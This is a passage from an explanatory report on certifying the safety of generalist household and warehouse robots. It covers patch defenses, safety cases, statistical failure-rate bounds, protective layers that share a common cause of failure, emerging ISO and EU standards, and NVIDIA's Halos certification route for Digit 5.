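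Watanabe and colleagues fixed this by varying everything except hue. Their version, ChromaGuard, succeeded in 95.0% of trials under ordinary light and 88.8% under the spotlight, so making a robot robust to lighting doesn't have to make it worse at telling colors apart. With π0.5, however, ChromaGuard succeeded in only 51.3% of trials under ordinary light, because that model often confused the colors even before the extra training.

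### Delays and false alarms

Repairing images takes time while the robot is working and can spoil good images. RECLAIM roughly doubles the average time per control step, so a one-minute task takes about two minutes if the arm waits for each decision.

The working time lost to those alarms depends on what happens after each one. If the arm pauses for two seconds each time, it loses about 3% of its working time. If a person has to restart it and that takes a minute, it loses about half. Reporting only the false-alarm rate therefore leaves out much of what an operator needs to know.

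### Why the percentages can't be ranked

Researchers score filters mainly by the share of episodes without a collision, and hardened policies by the share of tasks completed under a disturbance. A robot that never moves would score 100% on the first measure and zero on the second, so 74% task success doesn't make a hardened policy better than a filter with 69% collision avoidance.

Huang and colleagues use a fairer score, the share of runs in which the robot finishes the task without a collision. Nguyen and colleagues use a similar score, which can be much lower than ordinary task success. In a test with small errors in the robot's movements, a policy trained for safety finished 55.1% of its tasks, but only 28.6% without a violation.

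The published AEGIS results don't include this combined score, but we can calculate bounds on it. With the gripper free to rotate, π0.5 with AEGIS avoided collisions in 68.9% of episodes and completed the task in 67.5%. These add up to 136.4%, so the robot must have done both in at least 36.4% of episodes. Without the filter, it avoided collisions in 17.1%, so it can't have done both more often than that. AEGIS therefore at least doubled the share of episodes in which the robot completed the task without a collision.

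The same calculation doesn't work for the patch defenses, because their studies don't count collisions. With Yin and Zhang's attention training, OpenVLA succeeded in 74.1% of simulated episodes under a patch. The share of episodes that were both successful and collision-free could be anywhere from zero to 74.1%.

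## What could a safety case for a generalist robot rest on?

Someone deciding whether to approve a robot for a kitchen needs good reason to think it will rarely hurt anyone while doing its jobs there. A collision rate or a task score alone isn't enough. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and the car industry set out their reasons in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

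In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the formal practice of writing safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. They want developers to start the case when they start the design and keep it current until they retire the system. A company that writes its case only at the end risks what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision the company has already made. Sinha and colleagues also call it a misconception that developers can deal with safety after building a capable robot.

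### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the arm stops before it reaches a person". Evidence is something a reviewer can check, such as a measurement, a test result or a proof. The argument is the explanation of why the evidence supports the claim.

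Developers tend to leave out the argument that connects their evidence to their safety claim. Feakins and colleagues criticize a published template for AI models that attaches test results directly to the claim that a model poses no risk of new cyberattacks, so a reader can't tell why passing the tests should mean there is no risk.

Suppose the claim is that a robot will never push with more than 160 N if it pins an adult's forearm against a counter. The evidence is the weight of the arm, a certificate for the controller that limits the arm's speed, and force measurements. The argument is that a 12 kg arm stays within 160 N at speeds up to 0.23 m/s according to the standard collision model, that the controller keeps the arm below that speed, and that the measurements confirm the model in the poses the robot uses. A reviewer can then see that the case might fail if, for example, the robot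 is holding something sharp or the forearm belongs to a child.

### A case for a kitchen helper

Agility Robotics began work on its humanoid by asking "safe for what? For where? And for whom?" In this example, the robot has wheels and one arm and works in the home of two healthy adults. It unloads the dishwasher, wipes the counters and carries plates to the table. The owners keep knives and cleaning chemicals in a locked cupboard. The top claim is that the robot seriously injures someone less than once per million hours of operation.

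If a company sold 100,000 of these robots and each worked four hours a day, together they would work 400,000 hours a day. Even a limit of one serious injury per million hours would then allow one every two and a half days. Testing can't settle whether that is acceptable, so the safety case has to include an argument for the limit as well as evidence that the robot meets it.

The top claim splits into four branches.

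| Branch | Example of a claim | Best evidence available | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded contact | The arm stays below the force limit when it touches someone | Certified controller, physical measurements | Sharp or hot objects, frail people |
| Avoided collisions | The arm stops or turns before it hits anything | Proof about motion, simulated tests | Obstacles missing from the map or in the wrong place |
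| Sound perception | The robot locates people and objects to within a stated error | Statistical tests | Scenes unlike the tests, attackers |
| Acceptable choices | The robot doesn't leave plastic on a hot stove | Benchmark scores | Hazards that nobody thought of |

Bounded contact is the only basis for a safety case that does not depend on reliable perception. It also has the most mature evidence, since engineers can certify hardware and measure forces. Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* reports that Digit passed a field inspection by a nationally recognized test laboratory at a customer's warehouse. An inspection like this is useful evidence about the robot at that site, but much weaker evidence about it in a kitchen.

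A proof that a filter prevents collisions still leaves other parts of the safety case to supply most of the evidence. If the filter relies on a 3 cm safety margin, the perception branch must provide evidence that measurement errors never exceed 3 cm.

The branch on acceptable choices has the weakest evidence, partly because nobody has a complete list of the hazards. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARGOS* that a traditional hazard analysis starts from a fixed list of functions, such as "navigate" and "lift", and works out what could go wrong with each. A robot that accepts any instruction has no such list. Their software breaks an instruction into parts, looks up the risky properties of each part and asks a language model how those properties could combine. It generated 365 hazard scenarios from 48 starting situations. This can help engineers find hazards they would have missed,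 but it can't show that they have found them all.

One of the scenarios shows how the branches can conflict. A robot is carrying hot soup when a child runs in front of it. An emergency stop avoids the collision but spills the soup on the child. Chen and colleagues' software proposes requiring the robot to brake more gently when it carries something hot.

Gentle braking reduces spills, but the robot needs more room to stop. If it moves at 0.5 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s², it stops in a quarter of a second. In a pot 20 cm wide, the soup rises about 2 cm at the front edge, even before any sloshing. Braking at 0.5 m/s² reduces the rise to half a centimeter but takes a full second. The robot travels 19 cm farther and a person walking toward it covers another 1.2 meters, so the robot has to start braking when the person is about 1.4 meters farther away. A team that worked on the force limit and the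 spill separately could miss this tradeoff.

### How many clean hours are enough

The most direct evidence for the top claim would be a long record without serious injuries. Suppose dangerous failures occur at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, we set this probability to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

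With no dangerous failures in n hours, we can be 95% confident that the dangerous failure rate is below 3/n per hour. Showing a rate below one per million hours therefore takes about three million hours without a dangerous failure. If one occurs along the way, the total needed rises to about 4.7 million hours.

Claims Journal reports 65,000 hours for Digit. Even if none of those hours included a dangerous failure, they would support an upper bound on the dangerous failure rate no lower than about 5 in 100,000 per hour, or one failure every 22,000 hours. That is 46 times the rate in the kitchen helper's top claim, and it applies only to work behind barriers.

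A large fleet can collect hours much faster. According to *Agility Launches Digit 5* (Koetsier, 2026), the robot can work 20 hours a day. Five hundred of them would reach three million hours in 300 days. But the company would have to deploy them among people before it had the evidence that they were safe there, so it needs other grounds for the first deployments.

Benchmarks cover far less time. The 1,600 episodes of SafeLIBERO, at around 15 seconds each, total about seven hours of motion. If a filter got through all of them without a collision, the result would support an upper bound on the collision rate of about one every two hours. Developers can simulate millions of hours, but they would then have to argue that the simulator reproduces whatever causes injuries in real kitchens.

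Testing the assumptions behind a proof has the same statistical limit. Suppose engineers compare 30,000 independent position measurements with the true positions and never find an error above 3 cm. The rate of larger errors is then probably below one in 10,000. At 20 measurements a second, that rate would still allow one about every eight minutes. Many of these errors would happen far from any obstacle and do no harm, but the proof assumes that they never happen.

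### Two layers and one camera

Since such low rates are hard to show by testing, engineers usually combine several layers of protection. If two independent layers each miss 1% of hazards, together they miss only 0.01%.

Independence also greatly reduces the amount of testing needed. At 95% confidence, 300 trials without a miss are enough to show that a layer misses less than 1% of hazards, so two layers need 600 trials. Showing directly that the pair misses less than 0.01% would take 30,000.

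The saving disappears if one fault can disable both layers. Let p be the share of hazards that each layer misses, and let β be the share of those misses that come from a common cause. The share that gets past both layers is

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If p is 1% and β is 0.1, this is 0.1% + 0.0081%, or about 0.11%. That is 11 times the figure for independent layers, and the common cause accounts for nearly all of the total. A third layer with the same weakness could not bring the total below 0.1%.

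In the kitchen, the VLA might steer around people while a filter also keeps the arm away from them. If both use the same camera, steam on the lens can make both miss a person. If each alone misses 1% of hazards, and half of those misses come from the camera, adding the filter only reduces the miss rate from 1% to just over 0.5%.

A second camera removes some common causes of failure, such as a broken cable, but steam may fog both lenses. It is better to pair a camera with a force limit that uses only the joint sensors, or with a sense of touch. The Italian company Generative Bionics is building a humanoid with a skin that senses force, contact, proximity and temperature, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026).

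Layers can share a weakness without sharing any parts. Two detectors from different companies may both miss someone lying on the floor if both were trained mostly on images of people standing. A safety case should therefore include tests that disturb all the layers at once and count how often they fail together, because testing each layer separately can't reveal β.

### What each kind of evidence can carry

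Evidence about the robot's actuators can support a claim about how badly it could hurt someone, while evidence about its perception can support a claim about how often it gets into a dangerous situation.

A safety case can combine physical limits with hardened perception. Suppose someone comes within the kitchen helper's reach ten times an hour. If every missed detection led to a serious injury, the detector could miss only one encounter in ten million, and showing this would take 30 million encounters without a miss. If limits on speed and force prevented serious injury in 99 of every 100 missed encounters, the detector could miss one in 100,000, and showing this would take 300,000 encounters without a miss, a hundredth as many.

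The calculation assumes that the people the detector misses are no easier to hurt than anyone else. This may be false, since a small child crouching behind a cupboard door is harder to detect and easier to injure. The safety case would need separate figures for children.

Deliberate attacks weaken perception evidence further. The 3/n rule works when the test scenes are a fair sample of the scenes the robot will meet, but an attacker looks for a scene where the robot fails. Thousands of clean encounters with ordinary visitors are very weak evidence of how the robot would respond to a patch designed to fool it. For this kind of risk, the safety case could rest on an argument that attackers have no access to the model or the room, the results of test attacks by outside experts, or limits that don't use the camera. The last option is the strongest for injuries from contact.

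Physical limits do little to support the branch of the safety case on acceptable choices, so the company has to combine benchmark scores with restrictions on the job, such as the locked cupboard. A score of 90% on questions about dangerous instructions can't support a claim of one injury per million hours, because the questions aren't a sample of what people will ask and a 10% error rate is far too high.

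### After an update or a new job

Lee and colleagues point out that traditional safety cases describe a system that stays the same after approval. AI products often depend on models that another company maintains and may change without notice. A robot that gets its decisions from a model in the cloud could therefore start behaving differently overnight, even if its hardware stays the same.

The table shows which evidence survives some changes to the kitchen helper.

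| Change | Evidence that still applies | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the VLA | Speed and force limits, tests of a separate human detector | Tests of choices, and of any filter that reads the VLA's internal activity |
| New human detector | Speed and force limits | Detection tests, and the stopping distance if the detector is slower |
| Carrying soup | Certificate for the speed controller | Braking, contact limits, spill tests |
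| A grandchild comes to stay | Certificate for the speed controller | Contact limits, detection tests, choices about food and objects |

The grandchild matters even if the robot stays the same. A speed of 0.23 m/s is acceptable if the robot pins an adult's forearm, but the limit for a pinned face is 0.07 m/s, and a small child's face can be level with the counter. The owners would have to slow the robot down, keep the child out of the kitchen or switch the robot off.

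Frequent updates make it very hard to build up clean hours. Five hundred robots working 20 hours a day collect 300,000 hours a month. If the company replaces the model every month, no version has enough hours to show a rate below one in 100,000 hours. The company could argue that the new version is close enough to the old one for some of the old hours to count, but it would need evidence, such as results from running both versions on the same recorded scenes. It is easier to keep the components that prevent injuries separate from the VLA and update them rarely.

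Updates can also fix dangerous faults, so a rule that made every update prohibitively expensive could leave robots less safe. A company can decide in advance which tests a new version must pass and which results from actual use should lead it to withdraw a version.

### Standards and law in December 2026

No international standard yet covers everything in this safety case. The best-known new standard is ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need power to stay upright. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* lists it as a committee draft, and DIN, the German standards body, says work on a European version began in January 2026. In September, Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported that it still had no publication date. In December, Robotics & Automation News reported that international standards for humanoids were still in development.

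The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not cover a humanoid in a home kitchen. It also leaves out the hazards of carrying dangerous loads such as acids. A second part, about fitting the robot into a particular application, is still to come.

ISO 13482, which covers service robots, fits the kitchen helper more closely. The edition in force dates from 2014, before VLAs existed. ISO's *Robotics* (2024) is a draft revision covering robots for personal and commercial use. According to Le Fil Robotique, it was in the final approval stage but still unpublished in September.

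ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is the main document on AI in safety functions. Besides the use of AI to design safety functions, it covers using AI inside a safety function and using a conventional safety function to protect people from AI-controlled equipment. A certified speed cap on a VLA-controlled robot is a conventional safety function, while a learned human detector that triggers a stop is AI inside a safety function. The detector is much harder to approve because its errors become errors of the safety function.

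TR 5469 offers guidance but sets no requirements, according to the certification company Nemko. ISO and IEC are writing the requirements in a successor, TS 22440. Its first part covers the same uses of AI as TR 5469, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. The third part contains worked examples, and the comment period for a committee draft of it closed on April 11, 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. Until TS 22440 is published, an assessor has to judge a learned detector using guidance and standards for conventional electronics.

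Self-driving cars offer a model for the case as a whole. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, calls for a safety case and lists what it should address, but doesn't set a test that every vehicle must pass. Once the vehicle is on the road, the developer should also keep measuring whether the assumptions in the case still hold, which suits a robot whose tasks keep changing. However, a car has a narrower job, and a list of road hazards leaves out things a generalist robot might handle, such as peanuts or bleach.

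The EU Machinery Regulation will apply from January 20, 2027, before most of these standards are published. Changes to the timetable of the EU's AI Act don't delay it, according to Le Fil Robotique. A trade guide reviewed five relevant ISO documents in September, and none had been published. Manufacturers will therefore have no finished standard to follow when they show that a walking robot complies with the regulation. The same humanoid may also fall under different standards in a factory and in a service job, so buyers have to decide where a robot will work, and with whom, before choosing one.

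The regulation the EU adopted in 2023 requires an independent body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. This description clearly covers a detector that keeps learning in use, but it is less clear whether it covers one that stops learning before it leaves the factory.

China is planning mandatory standards of its own. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that the industry ministry opened a one-week consultation in early December on plans for nine standards, covering topics such as humanoid ethics and mechanical and electrical safety. These are proposals to write standards, so manufacturers can't comply with them yet. *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (Xinhua, 2026) describes a broader draft plan from August, which includes methods for testing what the robots can do.

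### Making human detection safety-rated

Digit 5 can work without barriers only if it reliably detects people, so Agility wants to turn its learned detector into a certified safety function. In June, NVIDIA (2026) launched Halos for Robotics, a package of computers, software and inspection services for this purpose, and announced Agility as its first user. Digit 5 will run its human detection on the package's IGX Thor computer.

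NVIDIA runs the neural network on the main processor, while the logic for stopping the robot can run on a separate "safety island", a part of the chip with its own power, clock and connections. NVIDIA rates the island as capable of SIL 3, the second-highest level in IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. For a function in continuous use, that level allows at most one dangerous failure per ten million hours.

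NVIDIA's example design for warehouses uses cameras mounted around the building. Software finds people and vehicles in the images and turns their movements into events, such as "a person entered the loading area". It combines events from several cameras and discards any that arrive late. A simple program on the safety island then slows or stops the robot. Another program checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike the training data. If it finds a problem, the safety island stops relying on the cameras and returns to the robot's onboard protection.

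A manufacturer can ask NVIDIA's laboratory to inspect its use of the package, then take the resulting certificate to an outside company, such as TÜV Rheinland, for final certification. Agility plans to follow this route and have Digit's software checked against IEC 61508, ISO 13849 and TR 5469.

This is the most serious attempt so far to make a humanoid's perception safety-rated, and isolating the stop decision is an improvement over running everything on one computer. But the detector can still make mistakes when the computer running it works correctly. If the network mistakes a crouching worker for a bag, the safety island receives no event that would trigger a stop. The check for unusual images may not help, because a worker crouching in a well-lit warehouse can look ordinary. The safety case still needs the detector's miss rate, which neither company's announcement gives.

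NVIDIA can cite more than 18,000 engineering years of safety work on self-driving cars. That is good evidence about its chips and development process, but much weaker evidence about whether a robot will detect people in a warehouse. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026), Erikk Cass of iMerit, which supplies training data, says humanoid makers are about a decade behind self-driving companies in learning from unexpected situations. Cass has a commercial interest in saying so, but the small number of hours humanoids have operated near people supports the point.

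NVIDIA's position also creates a conflict of interest. It sells the platform, runs the laboratory that inspects products built on it, and leads the groups responsible for IEC 61508 and TS 22440. Liang (2026), in *Halos signals Nvidia's bid to make safety certification the robotics gateway*, sees certification as NVIDIA's way into the robotics market. The laboratory's accreditation and the use of an outside certifier reduce the conflict. They would reduce it more if the certifier ran its own tests on the detector instead of relying mainly on NVIDIA's inspection.

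One of NVIDIA's own examples uses better perception to remove a protection. An autonomous forklift often stops inside a trailer because its onboard sensors mistake the walls for obstacles. When the warehouse cameras show no workers in the loading area, the system temporarily switches off the forklift's onboard safety functions. It switches them back on if a worker appears or a camera fails, and TÜV Rheinland has inspected the concept. But while the functions are off, the cameras are the only layer of protection. If the cameras miss 1% of people, so does the whole system, whereas two independent layers that each miss 1% would together miss only 0.01%.

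Agility is adding another layer with FORT Robotics, a company that makes safety controls. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a pendant that lets a supervisor stop a robot, and systems that warn Digit about people beyond the range of its own sensors. The pendant is independent of the detector, but it works only if the supervisor reacts in time. The external systems may be less independent, since FORT is also developing products with NVIDIA's warehouse design. If Digit's detector and the external cameras ran the same software, one fault could affect both.

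Agility is due to deliver Digit 5 to its first customers in the first half of 2027 (Abdullahi, 2026, *Agility's New Digit 5 Robot Has $300M in Orders*). If 50 of the robots each worked among people for 20 hours a day, six months without a dangerous failure would lower the upper bound on the rate of such failures to about 1.7 in 100,000 per hour. Agility would need almost 17 times as many hours to show that the rate is no higher than one in a million per hour.
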